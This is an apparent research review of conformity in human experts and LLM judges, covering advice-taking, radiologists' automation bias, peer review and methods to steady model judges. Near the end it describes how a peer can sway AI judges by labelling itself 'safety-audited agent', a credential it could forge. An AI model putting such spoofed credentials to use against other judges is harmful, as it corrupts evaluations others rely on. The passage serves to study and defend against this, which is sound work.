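A person who makes one unusually bad guess will tend to improve on it anyway, so Pilgrim and Becker rated each person's skill by their answers to every question except the one under study. Even the most accurate people were more likely to improve than to get worse after seeing others' estimates, and the chance of improving didn't vary noticeably with skill. This finding is about who benefited rather than who was more easily swayed, and in most of their data Pilgrim and Becker could not measure how much influence each person had.

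It may seem odd that accurate people benefit from a less accurate group, but they need only give it a small weight. If a person keeps a share $w$ of the weight on their own estimate and gives the rest to the group's mean, Pilgrim and Becker show that they can expect to improve when

$$\sigma^2 > \frac{1-w}{1+w}\,\sigma_g^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the person's own error, $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the group mean's error, and the two errors are independent. For someone who keeps 80% of the weight on their own judgment, the fraction is 1/9, so they gain from the group unless their typical error is less than a third of the group's. At equal weights the fraction is 1/3, so a smaller advantage in skill is enough for listening to the group to make the person less accurate.

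### Knowledge and the discounting of advice

In studies of advice, one person usually gives an estimate, sees one adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. If the person starts at 200, sees 300 and settles on 230, they have moved 30% of the way to the adviser's estimate, so they gave the advice a weight of 30%.

*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tended to give their own opinions more weight than the adviser's, but less knowledgeable people gave the advice more weight than knowledgeable people did. People also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first answer. This distance effect probably doesn't explain why less knowledgeable people followed advice more, because their first answers will often be far from a good adviser's, which should make them follow it less. Using the advice improved accuracy, though by less than it could have.

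Adding advisers doesn't necessarily increase their total influence. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that, in a 2007 study by Yaniv and Milyavsky, people gave other people's opinions about the same combined weight whether there were two, four or eight. One explanation is that people can see the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind other people's. Giving eight opinions about the same weight as two wastes a lot of information if the eight are independent, but does little harm if they mostly repeat each other.

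*Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) seems to contradict the finding that less knowledgeable people defer more. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China made visual judgments together. Each partner gave the other's opinion nearly as much weight as their own, even when one was much better at the task. The less able partner therefore put too much weight on their own view, and the more able partner too little. Neither telling partners how they compared nor paying them for joint accuracy removed this "equality bias".

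Giving partners' opinions equal weight makes a pair much less accurate than its better member when their abilities differ widely. Suppose one partner is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, with independent errors. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they will be right 75% of the time, 15 percentage points below the better partner alone. In Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, gives the example of housemates choosing a utility supplier. They are likely to count everyone's opinion equally, even if one of them understands money far better than the rest.

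The two findings are compatible because one compares people with each other and the other compares them with the best weighting they could use. Suppose a novice should give their own view 20% of the weight and an expert should give theirs 80%, but the novice actually gives 45% and the expert 55%. The novice then follows others more than the expert does (55% against 45%), but far less than the 80% that would be best for the novice.

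People would behave this way if they yielded according to how confident they felt, and if confidence varied less than ability. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy on some questions. The psychologist Asher Koriat found in 2012 that whether more confident people are more often right on a two-option question depends on whether common knowledge points to the right answer. When it points to the wrong one, mistaken people can be the most confident. A weak labeller who shares a popular misconception may resist a correct label, while a labeller who has noticed the problem may hesitate and give in.

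Confidence explains only part of the equality bias. If the partners in the experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues had simply misjudged their own ability, feedback should have corrected most of the bias. Some may have weighted both opinions equally to be polite, or to share responsibility for mistakes. A worker who sees anonymous votes on a screen has less reason to do either, so the bias might be weaker in crowd labelling.

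### Advice from several AIs

Crowd workers may now see suggestions from several models at once. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied this situation in *More Isn't Always Better*, with 348 workers on a Japanese platform. Each worker used short profiles of real people to predict one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. For each of 50 cases, the worker answered, read the advice and answered again.

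The AIs were decision trees, which are simple sets of rules learned from past cases, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions. Each tree was right on exactly 70% of the cases. The workers' first answers were right 64% of the time.

In the main experiment, 260 workers saw advice from one, three or five AIs. On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one AI and 68% with three. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs weren't significantly better than one on any task. A worker who always copied a single AI would have scored 70%, so the typical worker with one AI on the dating task trusted it too little.

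Workers didn't clearly follow larger panels more. When they initially disagreed with the AIs on the income task, they switched 54% of the time with one AI, 64% with three and 60% with five, and these differences could be due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that several advisers get about the same total weight whatever their number. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found the same levelling off on questions without a right answer. Among its 94 participants, three AI agents changed opinions on social issues more than one did, but five had no greater effect than three.

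Whether the AIs agreed mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows what workers with three AIs did when their first answer differed from the AIs' majority answer.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, AIs unanimous | Right answers lost, AIs unanimous | Wrong answers corrected, AIs split | Right answers lost, AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
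| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Workers followed a unanimous panel about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. They were responding to the agreement itself, and the written explanations apparently did little to help them spot mistakes. Following the panel was still reasonable, because the AIs were right more often when they all agreed. The figures for how often workers gave up correct answers are less certain than the others, because a unanimous panel was seldom wrong on a case the worker had got right.

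In panels of five AIs, workers switched to the majority less often when one AI dissented. The rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. It also fell from 88% to 74% on the income task, but that could be chance. In this respect, the workers were more like Asch's participants than the small language models in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, which barely responded to one dissenting peer. However, Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control when the AIs disagreed. The AIs probably disagreed on more ambiguous cases, so the cases themselves may explain some of the drop.

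When the five AIs split three to two, workers became less confident and their accuracy didn't improve. This probably helps explain why five AIs did no better than three. In a follow-up with 88 more workers, giving the AIs names, human faces and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor how often workers switched.

Tsuchiya and Baba asked workers whether the AI seemed more intelligent than they were. In two of the nine combinations of task and panel size, workers who agreed more strongly also switched more often, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.48. The other seven correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.30 and could be due to chance. With only about 30 workers in each group, this is weak evidence that people yield more when they feel less able than their advisers. The study didn't compare accurate workers with inaccurate ones, and it doesn't show whether the workers who felt less able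 really were.

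## Are less experienced professionals swayed more?

Wrong verdicts usually mislead less experienced professionals more often than experienced ones. This is sometimes because they follow advice more readily and sometimes because they know less and so recognise fewer mistakes. Experience is a poor predictor of who benefits from AI help overall. Among scientists reviewing grant proposals, the most eminent were the hardest to sway, although they didn't seem to be better reviewers.

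### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

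| Experience | Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

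The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the study can't show directly how many right answers they gave up. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a reader adopts the suggestion on a share $f$ of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise uses their own judgment, which is right a share $a$ of the time. Their accuracy is then

$$f + (1-f)a \quad \text{when the suggestion is right}$$

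$$(1-f)a \quad \text{when it is wrong}$$

and the difference between the two is $f$. On this model, inexperienced readers adopted the suggestion in 60% of cases and were right in 49% of the rest. Very experienced readers adopted it in 37% and were right in 72% of the rest. The inexperienced readers therefore seem to have followed more and known less. The model assumes that both kinds of mammogram were equally hard, which may not be true.

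It was reasonable for the inexperienced readers to follow the suggestions more, because the suggestions were right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. The figures in the table imply that inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of those 40, moderately experienced ones on 64% and very experienced ones on 71%, so the two less experienced groups would have been more accurate if they had copied every suggestion. Similarly, among people taking advice on estimates, novices followed others more than experts did but less than they should have. But a hospital would gain nothing from a radiologist who copied every suggestion, since it could use the software alone.

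*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI rather than to a working product.

### Two later tests

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) is close to a replication and adds the missing reading without AI. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

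Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

All three groups were about equally likely to pass these scans without help, so a lack of skill at reading them doesn't obviously explain why the inexperienced readers shifted more. They may have been less sure of their answers. But each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, so one suggestible reader could account for much of the difference.

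*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among student radiographers and 4.3% among qualified ones. The students also trusted AI more, which is a reason to follow it separate from their inexperience.

### Knowing less without following more

Doctors with less expertise can be misled more often even if they are no more willing to follow advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which the doctors could accept or reject. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong.

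Among the less expert doctors, 42% were fooled by both wrong diagnoses, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Gaube and colleagues also report that radiologists were about 40 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 38 points more accurate. These figures imply the following rates of agreement.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
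| Agreed with right diagnoses | 90% | 75% |
| Agreed with wrong diagnoses | 50% | 62% |
| Agreed overall | 80% | 72% |

The less expert doctors agreed with the advice less often overall, but they accepted more wrong diagnoses because they were worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. In the simple model, the two groups adopted advice about equally often (40% and 38% of the time), but radiologists were right 84% of the time when they used their own judgment, compared with 60% for the other doctors.

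This differs from the mammogram result, where inexperienced readers also appeared to follow more. One possible reason is that Gaube and colleagues compared different specialties, while Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists at different career stages. An emergency doctor may be a confident senior physician who reads fewer X-rays.

The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the doctor's alternative was also wrong. They also didn't test the doctors without advice.

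Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses. Evaluators' stated opinions of a source may therefore be a poor predictor of how much it sways them.

Within each group, none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of practice, significantly predicted who would be fooled. However, radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate in their diagnoses overall.

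### Experience and the benefit of AI help

If less experienced radiologists follow AI more, they should gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right a share $q$ of the time. In the simple model, its help changes a reader's accuracy by

$$f(q-a)$$

so a weak reader should gain more than a strong one even if both follow the AI equally often.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, did not find that less experienced radiologists were swayed more. They studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimates. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance from the true probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

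The researchers used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and past use of AI tools to predict how much each radiologist would benefit. Error fell by 0.07 points among those expected to benefit more and by 0.09 among the others, so the prediction didn't identify who would benefit more. Skill didn't reliably predict the benefit either. Weaker radiologists were estimated to gain more, as expected, but this relationship could easily have been due to chance.

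Like Pilgrim and Becker in their work on estimates, Yu and colleagues took care not to mistake one-off errors for low skill. They measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another. When they used the same X-rays for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of benefit, a highly significant result.

These findings don't show that inexperienced radiologists resist bad advice as well as experienced ones do. Yu and colleagues measured changes in accuracy, not how far radiologists moved towards the AI. A group that follows the AI more can gain on some cases and lose on others, leaving its average accuracy unchanged. The AI also rarely made very large mistakes. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average in the 176,130 readings where the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, and rose by 17 points in the 371 readings where it was off by more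 than 80. The comparisons by experience combined all the readings.

One older analysis found that computer prompts hurt the best mammogram readers most. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review, describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without prompts. For the 44 less discerning readers, prompts raised the share of easier cancers they caught by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discerning, prompts lowered the share of difficult cancers they caught by 14.5 points. Perhaps the best readers searched less carefully when the computer marked nothing. However, the size of that drop is doubtful, because there were only six such readers and Povyakalo and colleagues used the same data to choose the cutoffs for reader skill and cancer difficulty.

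### When the second reader knows the first result

In many breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram, and in some the second can see what the first decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not, using records of 1.1 million women in England. The readers decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. If they disagreed, a third reader or a group made the decision.

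Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with a colleague's decision to recall in 69.8% of cases when they could not see that decision and 74.7% when they could. Seeing it therefore turned about one in six of the expected disagreements into agreements. When the first reader had not recalled a woman, the second recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision.

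If a second reader agrees to a doubtful recall, nobody else reviews it. Programmes where second readers could see the first reader's verdict recalled slightly more women in the end than programmes where they could not (4.16% against 3.96%), and a smaller share of the recalled women had cancer (20.6% against 22.1%). Screening found cancer in about the same share of all women in both groups. Some of these differences probably came from the screening centres themselves, because first readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind.

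The influence was modest compared with that in the experiments on AI suggestions. Second readers were more accurate than first readers, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that the second readers were often more senior. The study may therefore mostly show how strong judges respond to the verdicts of somewhat weaker ones. It didn't test whether less experienced second readers conformed more.

A decision not to recall can also sway a colleague. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study of a programme that recalled every woman on whom its readers disagreed. Screening caught 83% of cancers when second readers couldn't see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could. The programme switched between the two methods each month, so differences between centres are unlikely to explain the gap. Because every disagreement led to recall, a second reader could change the outcome only by flagging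 a woman the first reader had passed. The lower figure suggests that second readers did this less often when they could see the first decision.

Those extra flags can be valuable. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), which covered 99,013 mammograms, second readers who didn't know the first reader's verdict recalled 612 women the first reader had cleared, and 82 of them had cancer.

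### Scientists who see other reviewers' scores

Reviewers of scientific work also differ in reputation, which may affect how they treat a colleague's verdict. For *Social Influence among Experts* (2019), Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 research proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal from 1 to 8, then saw an invented range of scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, that was entirely above or entirely below their own. The organisers awarded the money using only the reviewers' original scores.

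Reviewers changed their score in 47% of reviews, nearly always towards the other reviewers' scores and usually by one point. In 30 further reviews, reviewers could revise their score without seeing anyone else's, and none did, so ordinary inconsistency explains little of the movement. The reviewers who saw other scores had several colleagues agreeing against them, so most should probably have moved at least a little, which means they were too attached to their own scores on average.

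The highest-status reviewers changed their scores least often. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured status by h-index, the largest number $h$ such that a scientist has $h$ publications with at least $h$ citations each. Reviewers in the top tenth, with an h-index of 68 or more, changed their scores about 26 percentage points less often than those in the bottom half, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Reviewers between these two groups didn't clearly differ from the bottom half, so the rate of score changes didn't fall steadily as status rose.

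Teplitskiy and colleagues found little sign that the eminent reviewers were more skilled, which would have justified their reluctance to change their scores. They estimated the quality of each review by how close its score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same proposal, and this had almost no correlation with the reviewer's h-index. The measure is rough, because an unusual score may come from the one reviewer who noticed a serious flaw, and because most participants reviewed only one proposal.

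Women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to change their scores, even after the researchers allowed for academic rank, h-index, confidence and expertise. The difference was largest where few of the reviewers were women and disappeared where about 60% were. Women and men were about equally confident in their reviews, and their scores were about equally close to the average. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that women in mostly male fields may have assumed that the other, anonymous reviewers were more competent.

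The direction of the disagreement mattered too. Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. They may have thought it worse to miss a flaw than to be too harsh. In such a panel, one low score can hurt a proposal more than one high score can help it.

### Who speaks first

Influence may be weaker when reviewers have already written full reviews. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested this at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. For 1,544 borderline papers, the researchers randomly chose whether to ask the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that only the order would differ.

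Many reviewers complied, and the average initial score of the reviewer who opened the discussion was 4.03 out of 6 in one group and 2.76 in the other. The conference accepted 21% of the papers with positive openers and 25% of those with negative openers, whereas papers with positive openers should have done better if reviewers follow whoever speaks first. The difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher for papers with positive openers. Any advantage from a positive opener was therefore probably small.

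Reviewers may still have influenced each other. In both groups, they could read all the reviews before the discussion, and their scores moved closer together. The experiment shows only that who spoke first made little difference.

Agreement after discussion isn't evidence that reviewers found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If it had led reviewers towards the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

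They also cite a 1992 experiment in which people who chose to speak first influenced their group much more than people the researchers picked at random. An assertive person may therefore sway a panel through personality rather than by speaking early. But the group knew the choice was random, which may have weakened the speaker's authority.

### Skill, confidence and status

Senior professionals usually have more skill, confidence and status than junior ones, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these traits makes senior professionals harder to sway. The X-ray experiment gives the best evidence that skill matters, because the less expert doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses without accepting more advice overall.

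The evidence on confidence is mixed. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* that the inexperienced readers in the mammogram experiment were less confident in their ratings. But they gave those ratings after seeing the suggestions, so some of their doubt may have come from disagreeing with the supposed AI. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, yet many still accepted the bad advice, possibly because they had doubts about it but no better diagnosis to offer.

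Status itself seems to matter among scientists, since the eminent reviewers were swayed less without being measurably better or more confident. But the researchers couldn't assign status at random, and eminent scientists may differ in other ways, such as being more stubborn or having less time to reconsider. None of the medical experiments measured status separately from experience.

The word "junior" has no fixed meaning in this research. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a review of studies on detecting lung nodules, found that definitions varied too much to reliably compare junior readers with senior ones.

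## Can prompting, reasoning or training make a weak judge steadier?

Prompts that encourage a model to stand firm help it keep right answers, but they also make it reject more corrections. Step-by-step reasoning can avoid this trade-off, but only when the model can work out the answer itself, which weak models can do less often. Of the three methods, training has given the best results on small models so far. Most of this evidence again comes from models answering exam questions rather than grading.

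### Reasoning and reflection

Reasoning halved conformity in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, but the peers there were always wrong.

Qu and colleagues also tested peers that gave correct answers. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step both before and after seeing its six peers' answers. In another, it answered as usual, saw the peers' answers, answered again, and could then reflect on the whole conversation and revise its answer.

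| | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Reasoning and reflection each cut both rates by similar proportions, between 36% and 43%. Whether this makes a model more accurate depends on how often its peers are right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time before it sees its peers' answers, the peers always agree with each other, and their errors are independent of the model's. Suppose also that the interventions don't change its first answers. If the peers are right 80% of the time, the model ends up right 69% of the time with no intervention and 66% with either one. If the peers are right only 40% of the time, it ends up right 45% of the time with no intervention, 52% with reasoning and 51% with reflection. Here, reasoning makes the model more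 accurate only when the peers are right less than about 67% of the time.

Reasoning and reflection seem to fail for different reasons. Reasoning made the models stick to their first attempt, which stayed in the conversation. When all the peers gave the right answer, the share of wrong first answers that models kept rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. Reflection mostly made models return to their first answers. They undid 47.9% of their harmful changes but also 29.8% of their beneficial ones, so they were only somewhat selective about which to undo.

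### Standing firm against listening

Hussain and Nielbo looked for a prompt that would avoid this trade-off. They tested their 23 open models with five prompts that demanded an immediate answer and one that asked for reasoning first. The table shows results for the reasoning prompt and four of the other five. It gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of right answers that models kept when peers were wrong and the share of corrections they accepted when peers were right.

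| Prompt | Right answers kept, MMLU | Corrections accepted, MMLU | Right answers kept, GPQA | Corrections accepted, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Adopt a confident, independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Decide on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
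| Reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the "decide on the merits" prompt themselves to improve both figures. They told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, and to favour neither the majority nor its own earlier view. The prompt did no better than the others. A model that can't check the answer can't distinguish a wrong peer from a right one, so an instruction to be careful applies equally to both.

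On 20 of MMLU's 57 subjects, such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, reasoning did help models keep 7.2 points more of their right answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. On the other 37, which depend on recall, reasoning didn't clearly change either measure. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the evidence, but a rater who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

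The models found the subjects with derivable answers harder than the others, so easy questions don't explain the benefit. But reasoning only helps when the model completes the derivation. On GPQA, the models rarely did, even though its science questions often have derivable answers, and reasoning made them reject corrections just as the other prompts did.

A weak judge can complete fewer derivations, so it should benefit less from reasoning. Qu and colleagues' results fit this, since their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Hussain and Nielbo's had at least 14 billion. But the studies also differed in design. Hussain and Nielbo's models reasoned once, after being shown the peers' answers, so they had no earlier reasoning to stick to.

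Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or running a program would help where reasoning doesn't, because the model wouldn't have to complete the check itself. They haven't tested this. This approach seems especially promising for weak judges, which could run code they would have difficulty tracing step by step.

### Training in a simulated quiz

Song and colleagues compared prompting with two kinds of training on KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz contest. Each of five models first answers 3,000 questions alone. It then answers them again after seeing a transcript of four earlier rounds and the answers of three to six scripted peers. A peer may repeat the model's original answer, offer a tempting wrong one, or contradict the model in a way that is easier to judge.

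The earlier rounds show the model how often each peer agreed with it, but not how often that peer was right. When peers gave tempting wrong answers, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. With no record of accuracy to go on, the model apparently put more trust in peers that had agreed with it.

Before turning to training, Song and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged the model to be confident and think critically. It helped mainly when the model couldn't see its peers' responses. On a set of hard maths problems, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 32% to 63% without peer responses, but lowered it from 37% to 34% with them. Asking models to reflect helped Qwen2.5-7B but hurt the Llama models.

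Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, made models easier to sway. The training examples included peers' answers and always ended with the right answer. Fine-tuning lowered the share of right answers that models kept (their resistance) by about 16 points and raised the share of mistakes they corrected (their utility) by about 7. The models may have learned to copy their peers. When peers offered the right answer, Llama-3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes, up from 44.1%, but when peers offered tempting wrong answers, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than before.

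Reinforcement learning worked better. The model wrote eight answers to each training question, and the training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. This returned resistance to within a point of its original level and kept some of the gain in utility. The most accurate version rewarded only correct final answers and included peers in the training questions. The table gives accuracy across all 3,000 test questions.

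| Model | Untrained, blind | Untrained, exposed | Trained, blind | Trained, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9% | 48.8% | 61.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9% | 43.8% | 55.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 52.3% | 70.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5% | 52.5% | 63.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.0% | 58.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% |

Song and colleagues report that training models with peers' answers visible reduced the accuracy they lost from seeing those answers by about 4% on average for larger models, but increased it by about 4% for the two 3-billion-parameter models. Larger Qwen models were better at resisting peers before training, so the training seems to have helped most where models were already steadier.

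Not every model in the table followed those averages. Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy to its peers after training than before, and Llama-3.2-3B lost about the same. But all five models, including both small ones, were more accurate with peers in view after training than before it. Training improved their answers, and most of that improvement remained when they saw their peers' answers. For someone choosing a judge, this higher accuracy may matter more than the size of the loss.

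A poor choice of training examples can make a model less accurate when it sees peers' answers. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B only on questions it had first got wrong. On one set of common-sense questions, the trained model scored 83% alone and 48% with peers. Any peer who backed the model's first answer in those training examples was wrong, so the model may have learned to abandon its first answer.

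In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with ordinary rewards for right answers solved 73.0% of a set of maths problems when it could see two peers' answers. When both peers were wrong, it solved 5.4%. A weak model that earns rewards by following good peers may never learn to solve problems without them.

### Making the majority useless as a clue

A more direct approach is to train a model on majority claims that don't help predict the right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to training questions, with half naming the right answer and half a wrong one. The model received a reward for every right answer, and a bonus when it gave one against a false majority. It was penalized for following a false majority or rejecting a true one. It received no bonus for agreeing with a true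 majority, since such a bonus could have taught it to follow majorities in general.

The method was tested on small models with two-option questions. The table shows the models' accuracy with no claim and with a false majority claim.

| Model | Untrained, no claim | Untrained, false majority | Trained, no claim | Trained, false majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 68.3% | 85.1% | 78.4% |
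| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6% | 25.4% | 64.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% | 70.1% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 72.5% | 82.6% | 77.4% |

Training also made the models more accurate when the majority was right. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 91.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 81.4% to 85.2%. The training examples had to balance true and false majorities. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on false majorities, it became more likely to change its answer in response to true ones as well.

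After supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of material, the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with no claim fell from 84.3% to 52.1%, which is about chance. In a sample of 50 written answers, fine-tuned models mentioned thinking independently 89% of the time but checked anything only 12% of the time, while models trained by reinforcement learning did some checking 91% of the time. A judge's statement that it ignored the majority is therefore poor evidence that it did.

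The gains were less consistent on a smaller set of 246 questions from the subjects used in training. On those questions, a false majority claim lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 3 points before training and 12 points after, because training had raised its accuracy much more without the claim than with it.

The method also teaches a model to ignore the majority. The majorities in training were right only half the time, but a panel of real judges is usually right more often than that, so a weak judge should often follow it. Wang and colleagues tested weak models only on multiple-choice questions and left grading to future work.

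Other recent methods also leave the question about weak judges open. *Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (2026) proposes estimating peers' influence on a model while it writes its answer and subtracting that influence, which needs no training. If the method subtracts the influence of good and bad peers alike, it will face the same trade-off as the prompts. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train AI judges and find that the training works even when weaker models provide the feedback. But the training aims to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers, not to change how it responds to other judges' verdicts.

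### Labels on peers

A designer can also change the information a judge gets about its peers. Soffer and colleagues told each model which group it belonged to and labelled its peers as members of the same group or a different one. The table shows how often models then followed a unanimous wrong majority. Without labels, they did so 13.3% of the time.

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
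|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when one peer from the other group gave the right answer, at 21.4% on average instead of 16.7%. When a human objected to six AIs, the rate was 20.0%, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AIs. That difference is small and barely significant, but it is the opposite of what anyone relying on a human reviewer to correct a panel of AI judges would want.

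Claims about safety had larger effects. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were labelled with a credential such as "safety-audited agent", and 6.2% of the time when they were labelled unaudited or unaligned. The rate reached 35.8% when the prompt also gave the model the credential and the only peer with the right answer lacked it. The credential was a few words in the prompt, so a dishonest peer could easily write it for itself.

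Soffer and colleagues found that when models reasoned step by step, most effects of group labels shrank and were no longer significant. They didn't repeat the credential test with reasoning, and they don't report whether labels affected small models more than large ones. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed less with every group label than with no label.

Job titles matter less than agreement among peers. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, giving one peer a title such as "research director" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% when peers disagreed, but by only about two percentage points when they all agreed on a wrong answer. Qu and colleagues also found that raising the number of titled peers from one to five made models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the untitled peers always backed the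 opposite answer, so the titled side also grew from one of six votes to five of six, and much of the increase may have come from the extra votes.

It isn't clear whether models are swayed more by people or by other models. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that human experts sway them more than other language models do, but the models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed AIs more readily than people. The word "expert" may explain the difference, since the people in Soffer's experiment were just "participants".

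Claims of authority or certainty can make a model less likely to accept an answer. Peers who sounded certain persuaded Hussain and Nielbo's models less often than peers who only stated an answer (18.6% against 22.8% on MMLU), while peers who gave a one-line reason persuaded them slightly more often. Recent AI judges may react to authority cues in a similar way. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested judges with an authority cue on the better of two responses. Five judges from 2026 changed between 26 and 35 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 7 and 14 for two judges from 2024. A cue that counted in the better response's favor would rarely have changed a verdict, so the newer judges probably marked the response down for it.

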